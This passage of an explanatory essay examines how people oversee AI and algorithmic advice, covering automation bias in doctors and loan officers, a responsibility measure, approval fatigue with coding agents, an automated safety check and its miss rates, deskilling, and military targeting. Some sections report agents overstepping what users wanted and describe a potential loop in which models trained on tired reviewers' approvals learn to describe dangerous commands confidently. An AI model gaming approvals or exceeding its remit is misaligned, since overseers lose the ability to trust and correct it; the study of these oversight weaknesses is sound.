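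In the paper, the team warns that a human in the loop makes people feel better about a decision but can't prevent a bad one if that human trusts the algorithm too readily. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) put it more strongly in the slides of their talk *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, where they call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" and add that "it's mostly AI that makes the decision".

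The experiments don't support the word "mostly". Even the algorithm modelled on criminals changed the share who favoured the friend by only 21 percentage points, so most participants would probably have made the same choice whichever advice they got. But the experiments do show that people failed to use information that should have made them suspicious. That alone weakens a safeguard that depends on people noticing when something is wrong.

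The experiments also left out the pressure to justify a disagreement, because the researchers told participants that nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. In a real personnel department, recruiters might be asked why they rejected a recommendation, which could make them more likely to follow it. They might also take more care, because a mistake would harm a real applicant.

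People may also follow bad advice because it suits them. In a game described in the same slides, one player could take money from another, and an algorithm also named an amount. The lower of the two amounts counted, so a player who went second could correct a greedy algorithm by asking for less. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that players took advantage of the machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them. The paper suggests that the person should decide and the machine should correct the decision. Misplaced trust doesn't explain the result, since a player can profit from a greedy proposal without believing it is fair.

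*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found more resistance. Participants often questioned whether the robot that advised them understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But someone who had adopted the robot's view without noticing, as some of ChatGPT's readers apparently did, would also give their own reasons and not mention following it blindly.

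What people say about AI advice is a poor guide to how they use it. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), a study of how advice affects honesty, cites a survey in which 8 per cent of respondents said they would trust mortgage advice from AI, about as many as would trust a horoscope for investment advice.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Medical diagnosis usually has a right answer, so researchers can plant errors in the advice and see who follows them. In an experiment recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To make the system credible, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced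 radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists had good reason to trust the system at first because the researchers had made it look reliable. With more time, they might have learned that almost a third of its suggestions were wrong. A better system might have given them less reason to look for errors.

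With language models, doctors can decide whether to ask for advice. A randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 tested whether this choice, together with training, protects them from automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered the limits of language models and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources.

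For 22 of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Doctors with error-free advice named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5 per cent of cases, while doctors with faulty advice did so in 76.1 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the difference was 14 points.

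Since half of the recommendations in the second group were sound, the loss in the other half was probably about twice the average. But the trial can't show how much of the difference was automation bias, because every doctor in the comparison group had correct advice and nobody worked without any. The doctors with faulty advice may have done worse because ChatGPT misled them, which would be automation bias, or only because it failed to help them with three difficult cases.

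*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below the level they reached without advice, while correct ones greatly increased the chance of a correct decision. The review also reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

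*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased answer about a rare blood disease, doctors' second attempts often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The doctors tended to rate these answers as neutral or poor, so a low opinion of the advice did not lead them to a better diagnosis. The estimated effect is extremely uncertain, with an odds ratio of about 46 and a confidence interval from 6 to nearly 5,900.

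### Measuring the person's share

These experiments compare groups that got different advice. To judge a single hospital or bank, we would want to know how much its staff add to what the system recommends. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose using information theory to measure how uncertain the person's choice remains once we know the system's output.

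Let *X* be the person's choice and *Y* the system's recommendation. The uncertainty about *X* is its entropy, *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*), measured in bits. A yes/no choice has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains on average when the recommendation is known. The person's responsibility is the ratio of the two:

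Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, a person's contribution to the outcome, as distinct from blame or legal liability. The measure is 1 if the person's choice is independent of the recommendation and 0 if the recommendation completely determines it.

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving half of all applicants and refusing the other half, and an officer follows 80 per cent of each kind of recommendation. Her decisions are also split evenly, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.8 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.2), or 0.72 of a bit, and her responsibility is 0.72. If she follows the software 95 per cent of the time, her responsibility falls to 0.29, and at 99 per cent to 0.08. Someone who sees only the software's output can predict most of the decisions of an officer who overrules one recommendation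 in twenty, even though she may feel quite independent.

The score also depends on how the recommendations are split. If the sepsis alert flags 10 per cent of patients and a doctor follows it for 95 per cent of both flagged and unflagged patients, the doctor treats 14 per cent of all patients. *H*(*X*) is then 0.58 of a bit and the doctor's responsibility is 0.49, although the doctor follows the software as often as the officer who scored 0.29. Scores from workplaces with different kinds of cases are therefore hard to compare. Douer and Meyer also print a second form of the equation that subtracts *H*(*X*) from the joint entropy where their definition requires *H*(*Y*). This error doesn't affect the evenly split example, but here it would give 0.29 instead of 0.49.

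If we treat the participants in the bridge dilemma as a single decision-maker who got each of ChatGPT's recommendations half the time, approval rates of 63 and 25 per cent give them a responsibility of about 0.89 on this measure. The advice reversed the majority judgement but left most of the variation in people's judgements unexplained, so an adviser can strongly influence a population without determining each person's decision.

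The measure captures how far a choice departs from what the recommendation would lead us to expect, but not whether the person had a good reason for it. A doctor who examines every patient carefully and agrees with the software because it is right gets the same low score as one who signs without looking. An officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 1.

Telling the careful doctor from the careless one requires cases where the software is wrong, because only the careful doctor's agreement should then drop sharply. Dratsch and colleagues tested this by planting errors, and the inexperienced radiologists did badly. The overall rate of agreement, the figure a hospital can most easily get from its records, does not distinguish the two doctors.

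### When following the advice is rational

It may also be sensible to aim for a low score. If the software is better at the task, someone who often overrules it will make more mistakes. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that people use advice to the extent that they believe the adviser, human or AI, is good at the task, which on the face of it is what they should do.

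Douer and Meyer make the argument precise with signal detection theory, which describes how to decide from uncertain evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of the patients on a ward have sepsis, and treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing a sick one. Without an alert system, a doctor should treat only if the symptoms are at least nine times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without it. If half of the patients the system flags have sepsis, the doctor should treat a flagged patient if the symptoms are at least as likely with sepsis as without it. If only 2 per cent of unflagged patients have sepsis, the doctor should treat one of them only if the symptoms are at least 49 times as likely with sepsis.

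The better the alert, the further apart these two thresholds are, and the less often the doctor's own observations will change the decision. A perfectly rational doctor would follow a very good alert almost every time and have almost no responsibility in Douer and Meyer's sense. In their laboratory experiments, participants sorted signals with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions of responsibility closely matched how participants behaved, except that those who were poor at sorting relied too little on a system that was much better than they were. They therefore contributed more than they should have, and part of what they contributed was errors.

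If people generally followed good advice and rejected bad advice, a person using a system should do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better.

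A trial with 50 American doctors found the same problem with a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* compared doctors who could use the model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

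In this trial, the advice had too little influence on the doctors' decisions. They gained almost nothing from a system that did better than they did on the test cases. But simply deferring to the system would have been risky, as the trial in Pakistan shows. Reliance helps only if people can tell when the advice is good, and neither trial suggests that doctors can do this reliably.

Later trials are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training or the workflow encourages them to collaborate with the model. It also notes that most randomised trials used written cases. In a written case, someone has already decided which symptoms matter, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to find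 them, so a model that outperforms doctors on written cases may not do so with real patients.

The argument for deferring is weaker still for moral advice, because it is unclear what would make one adviser better than another. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, found both about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred GPT-4 when they had to choose. This is some reason to think the advice was sensible, but participants can find two contradictory answers equally useful. The ChatGPT of December 2022 gave contradictory answers to the trolley problem, so anyone who followed its advice got an answer that depended on how they had worded the question or on chance.

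The rational case for following advice also considers only the person who receives it, or the organisation that wants fewer errors overall. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight concentrates on the person receiving the advice and neglects the person affected by the decision, who also needs room to understand and question it. A loan officer who always follows an accurate score may make fewer mistakes than any colleague. But that low error rate doesn't help an applicant whose score is wrong, who needs an officer still willing to read the file.

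## How people stop checking and lose the skill to check

A doctor or a loan officer may work with the same software for years, while an experiment on faulty advice lasts a few dozen decisions at most. Over those years, people can stop checking the software's recommendations and can also lose the skill to check them well.

### More proposals than anyone can check

Suppose an AI agent works on a company's computers and proposes 120 actions an hour, each of which needs a person's approval. A proper check takes 90 seconds, because the reviewer has to find out which files the action would change and who else uses them. She can properly check 40 actions an hour. To keep up, she could give every action 30 seconds, a third of the time it needs, or she could make the agent wait, but then the company loses two-thirds of the speed it paid for.

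If she checks 40 actions at random and approves the other 80 unread, she will find about a third of the harmful ones. She would do much better if she knew which 40 were risky, but finding that out also takes time. Harmful actions are usually rare. If one action in a hundred is harmful, she will check 320 actions in an eight-hour day and find about three that she should stop, so the other 317 checks will seem like a waste of time.

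Someone reviewing an agent also has more to keep track of than someone reading a single score. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it chooses and what it has already done, usually while trying to finish her own work. They write that users who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

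### Letting the agent run

Programmers already work under these conditions. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and edits software. In its original default setting, it asks before it runs a command or changes a file, so each request is a recommendation that takes effect only if the user accepts it. Users can also choose to approve everything automatically and let the agent work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

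*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measures the length of an agent's turns, meaning how long it works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was growing quickly. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks.

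Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all the agent's actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Users gain that much experience quickly because they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

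Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Instead of approving each step in advance, they let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, which moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This can be an improvement, because a programmer who approves forty small edits one by one may never notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is easier to see from the work as a whole.

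However, the interruptions are only weak evidence that people are watching closely. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interrupting. In 32 per cent of cases the user supplied missing information or a correction, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step when the agent asks about it. Part of the rise from 5 to 9 per cent may therefore be the same objections made later, when the agent may already have done damage such as deleting a database.

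People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The reviewer with 120 actions an hour faces the same problem.

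*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, provides independent data on almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7 per cent, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. They were plainly paying attention to whether the software worked.

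Even so, users left more and more of the coding to the agent. The share of sessions in which it wrote at least 99 per cent of the finished code rose from under 20 per cent in February to over 50 per cent in recent months. In such sessions, 65 per cent of what the agent wrote ended up in the finished code, compared with 56 per cent when person and agent wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues say the agent may have done better work, or users may have checked it less closely.

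Their security data make the second explanation more likely. Code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that person and agent wrote together, so users kept more of the agent's code when it was less safe. This isn't conclusive, because people may give agents different kinds of tasks when they leave all the writing to them, and the programmers were early adopters who had volunteered their data. But it fits a pattern in which users notice when a program crashes but miss security holes unless they look for them.

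### When approval becomes a reflex

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks risky actions in the user's place and allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

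Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by citing how people had used the old setting. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Almost half of active users had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

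A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before it started work, so they were willing to disagree when they saw a whole plan. A plan contains choices that users care about, and it gives them much more to judge than a request to run one command.

To test whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after testers had seen fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

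The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so programmers at work may well be more careful. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

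The published counts also show that a person would have added little to the automated check. It blocked 937 commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent instead of 89.0. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will catch what the machine misses, although a tester who had seen only the doubtful requests might have paid more attention to them.

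The number of harmful actions the check misses depends on what it has to recognise. Anthropic reports the results for real actions and artificial leaks in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
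| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements to the check | 7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain, because it rests on only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change, the check may treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

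The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Another AI model judged the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

All these figures come from a company that is assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. Willison (2026), an independent developer who commented on the announcement on his blog, accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking them. But he points out that the check still misses 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

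Poszler and Lange's review reports an assumption that a system's autonomy grows until people are out of the loop. Of the cases discussed so far, Claude Code comes closest to this, although its users and developer, not the agent, reduced people's role in individual decisions. Users grew tired of approval requests and switched many of them off. The developer then saw that the remaining approvals did not protect people well and changed the default. Users can still interrupt the agent or switch back to manual approval, but manual approval had already become a poor safeguard for most of them by the time the default changed.

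### The irony of automation

This problem is much older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, an operator's skills and awareness decline as the automated system becomes more capable, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most.

The sepsis alert shows how this could happen. Before the hospital bought it, a doctor might have recognised several cases a week by examining patients. Once the alert detects typical cases well, she needs her own judgement mainly for patients whose symptoms don't fit the usual pattern. These cases are the hardest, and she now has less practice to draw on. A better system will fail less often, but she will have even less practice when it does.

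People can lose awareness faster than they lose skill. Automation researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's perception and understanding of what is going on around them. A doctor who has followed a patient all night knows that the fever started after a transfusion, but one called in after an alert at four in the morning has to work this out from the record, however skilled she is. A programmer who interrupts an agent after forty minutes likewise has to work out what it has done.

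Specialists call this the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem, which makes the phrase even more ambiguous. The person still has a role and may even have to approve every action, but she has lost track of what the system is doing. She is still in or on the loop by Methnani and colleagues' definitions.

Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews and studies in which experienced programmers cope with too much information by taking shortcuts. They assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, since nobody can read everything. But a programmer who relies on them may know too little about the code to repair it when a test fails.

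People who learn their job with the system may never acquire the skill to check it. A hospital can rely for years on doctors who learned to recognise sepsis before the alert was introduced. When they retire, their successors may know the disease mainly through the number the system displays. A study that follows experienced staff for a few months can't detect this.

### What happened to doctors' detection rates

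The best-known evidence of skill loss with medical AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used. The detection rate without the software fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed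 more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, almost twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking.

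The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, which was also lower than the 28.4 per cent before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it. But the lower rate could also mean that something else changed between the two periods, such as the kind of patient or the pace of work. The difference between the AI examinations and the first period was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

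It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months, in order to rule out ordinary changes over time. If that is right, it also counts against rapid skill loss. They suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to a change in attention. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

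The distinction between skill and attention matters because attention can recover quickly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The table gives the results for the six experienced and seven less experienced doctors.

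| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither the less experienced nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. Three of the experienced doctors had a lower detection rate afterwards, and three had a higher one.

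The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect of exposure to AI may fade after the AI is removed. This would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Because this group was still learning, ordinary progress could also have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, but ordinary progress could have hidden a loss there too.

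The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Using AI for detection may make some doctors less attentive when they work without it, but nobody has yet shown that it permanently damages their ability. The findings may not carry over to other decision support systems, because in colonoscopy the doctor still moves the camera and looks at the screen throughout, which gives more practice than approving a finished recommendation.

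### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Regulators and companies rely on human oversight to keep AI agents safe. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI weakens the attention, critical judgement and task knowledge that good oversight requires. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that current ways of building and using agents make this worse.

There is good evidence that people check less carefully as they tire. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session went on, because approving requests wore them down. But fatigue after fifty requests may be gone the next morning, and the evidence for lasting damage is much thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' accounts of how dull and tiring it is to supervise an agent, and early findings that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity.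 But someone who lets a model write an essay is delegating the work, not overseeing it, and a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't show that a person has become less able to do it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train language models on human feedback and evaluate agents by whether users accept their work. An alert reviewer's decisions reflect the quality of a plan because she rejects poor ones, but a tired reviewer approves almost anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developer treats the tired reviewer's approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely. That reviewer's approvals then go into the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer is using approval as a substitute for correctness.

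An approval can give little information about whether a command is safe. In Anthropic's test, after fifty requests, testers approved about 95 per cent of the dangerous commands. If they approved 99 per cent of the safe ones, a safe command would be only 4 percentage points more likely to be approved than a dangerous one. If more confident descriptions also raised the approval rate for dangerous commands to 99 per cent, a system trained on approvals would gain as much from describing a dangerous command confidently as from replacing it with a safe one.

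Mitchell and colleagues call the loop potential and don't show that it has occurred in any deployed agent. A developer could weaken it by checking approvals against independent evidence, such as whether the code still worked a month later. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from other AI models in training. That reduces the influence of tired reviewers but also makes human feedback less useful as a correction.

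One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that reports of difficulty are already accumulating and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. The difference from search engines is their strongest point. The other two are weaker because the reports may come mostly from people who are struggling, and we can't infer how quickly users adjust from how quickly agents improve.

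Claude Code's users adapted by learning which requests were usually harmless, writing rules to approve them, and saving their objections for plans and visible failures. Some of this was sensible, and Anthropic's figures on interruptions suggest that many experienced users still intervene. But people can adapt only to mistakes they find out about. A programmer discovers within minutes that an agent has broken the program, and will be more careful next time. If a doctor follows a wrong risk score and the patient goes to another hospital, she may never learn that it was wrong. Unless someone tells her how such cases turned out, she will learn to trust the score.

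Mitchell and colleagues still support human oversight, but they want developers and deployers to design the work around what a reviewer can actually do, with measures such as breaks and practice without AI.

### Approving targets in war

Military targeting raises the same questions with far more at stake. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and dispassionate. They are responding to the argument that autonomous weapons, which feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, would be more ethical than soldiers. They argue that when killing becomes a process, those who carry it out come to see their targets as less than human and lose some of their capacity to act as moral agents, which includes the ability to hesitate or refuse.

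Poszler and Lange list a related loss of skill in moral judgement, "moral deskilling", among the effects of decision support on society. This loss is harder to measure than the one in colonoscopy, where researchers can compare doctors' detection rates before and after, because there is no accepted test of how well an officer weighs a civilian's life. Renic and Schwarz argue from history and moral philosophy, and their case concerns weapons that select and attack targets. Whether it also applies to software that only recommends targets depends on how much judgement is left to the officer who approves them.

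The time people spend on each approval gives some indication of how carefully they check. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to the report, the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

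The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must independently verify each target. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's description of his own work, so it doesn't establish how long reviews usually took. If his description is accurate, a civilian man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant would have passed the check even if the officer had spent ten minutes on it, because it confirmed only that the target was male.

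## What people can and cannot set in the system's calculations

If people catch few of the errors in a system's output, the quality of that output depends heavily on how people configured the system beforehand. Poszler and Lange's review reports the worry that humans will also lose the ability to configure these systems. Grumbach, Resta and Torlone (2024), in *Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, go further and suggest that control over such systems is an illusion. One of their reasons is that the inner workings of a neural network with billions of parameters are "almost impossible" to understand.

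People can often change a calculation without understanding it, and they may not be able to predict what the change will do. They can also understand a calculation that they have no power to change. How well a bank or a hospital can understand a calculation, change it and predict the effects depends on the type of system, which is easiest to see by comparing how different systems make the same decision.

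### A loan decision by rules, score and network

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed more than two payments in the past two years, anyone whose debts take up more than 40 per cent of their income, and anyone who has been in their job for less than six months. It approves everyone else. An employee who deletes the rule about jobs knows in advance that the change will benefit only the applicants who failed that rule and no other. Predicting the effect of a change gets harder with several hundred rules, because some will overlap or conflict, but the employee can still trace any refusal to the rule that caused it.

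A weighted score combines the same facts into one number. The bank might calculate it like this and approve everyone who scores at least 30:

score = 40 + 3 × years in job − 15 × missed payments − 0.5 × percentage of income spent on debts

The table shows the scores of three applicants, first with this formula and then with a penalty of 20 points for each missed payment instead of 15.

| Applicant | Years in job | Missed payments | Income spent on debts | Score | Score with higher penalty |
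|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 20% | 33 | 28 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 30% | 28 | 28 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 10% | 35 | 25 |

With the original formula, the bank approves A and C. If it lowers the threshold to 25, it approves B too, and the order of the applicants stays the same. The higher penalty moves C from first place to last, and with the threshold still at 30 the bank refuses all three. To approve two of them, it would have to lower the threshold to 28, and those two would be A and B instead of A and C. Staff can work out these effects for every past applicant before they change the penalty or the threshold.

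The weights are harder to interpret if an algorithm has fitted them to past loans. People with large debts tend to miss more payments, so if the bank removes missed payments from the formula and fits it again, the weight for debts will probably grow to compensate, though anyone can still read the new weight.

A neural network passes the same facts through layers of small units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose one unit calculates 2 × missed payments + 0.05 × percentage of income spent on debts − 3. The result is 0 for A, −1.5 for B and 1.5 for C, so the unit affects only C. If an employee doubles the unit's output, C's result will probably change, but the direction depends on how the units in the next layer process it. Even a small network with three inputs, two layers of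 100 units and one output has 10,601 adjustable numbers.

The bank can open the file and change any of these numbers, but it would have no good reason to pick one over another. It configures the network by retraining it. For example, if too many reliable applicants are refused, the bank can retrain the network with a heavier penalty for that mistake, which produces 10,601 new numbers. It can then run past applicants through the old and new networks and see whose result has changed. The threshold is as simple to set as before, because the network's output is a risk of default and the bank decides how much risk to accept.

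The bank can therefore configure all of these systems, but with the network it loses the ability to make one specific change and know that nothing else will change.

### The settings of a language model

A language model is a much larger neural network, and people can configure it in more ways. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to behave in a particular way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. OpenAI then rates the model's own responses using several "reward signals" and trains it to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's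 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

OpenAI decides which signals to use and how much weight to give each one. These weights are as easy to change as the penalty for a missed payment, but their effect is less direct. A higher penalty changes an applicant's score by a known amount, whereas a reward signal changes billions of parameters inside the model, and the developer has to test the model to find out the effect.

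A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives as text before every conversation. A bank could write, "Never recommend a refusal without giving the reason." The instruction takes effect immediately, and anyone with access to it can read it. But the model processes it as more text and usually follows it, but not always, while a rule-based system carries out its rules every time.

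Sampling settings determine how the model picks each word. It calculates a score *z* for every candidate, and a setting called temperature, *T*, turns the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

Suppose the only candidates are "approve" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "approve" 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 62 per cent. Close to zero, the model writes "approve" almost every time. The temperature has a mathematically exact effect, but only on how much the answers vary. A temperature near zero might have made ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem more consistent but no better, and the advice could still have depended on the wording of the question.

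The deployer can also decide which tools the model may use, such as a database of applicants or a program that sends letters. Ordinary software outside the model enforces this choice. If the model has no connection to the program that sends letters, it cannot send one, whatever text it produces. Withholding the connection is therefore more reliable than instructing the model not to send letters.

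The table shows who can usually change each setting. The details vary between products.

| Setting | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
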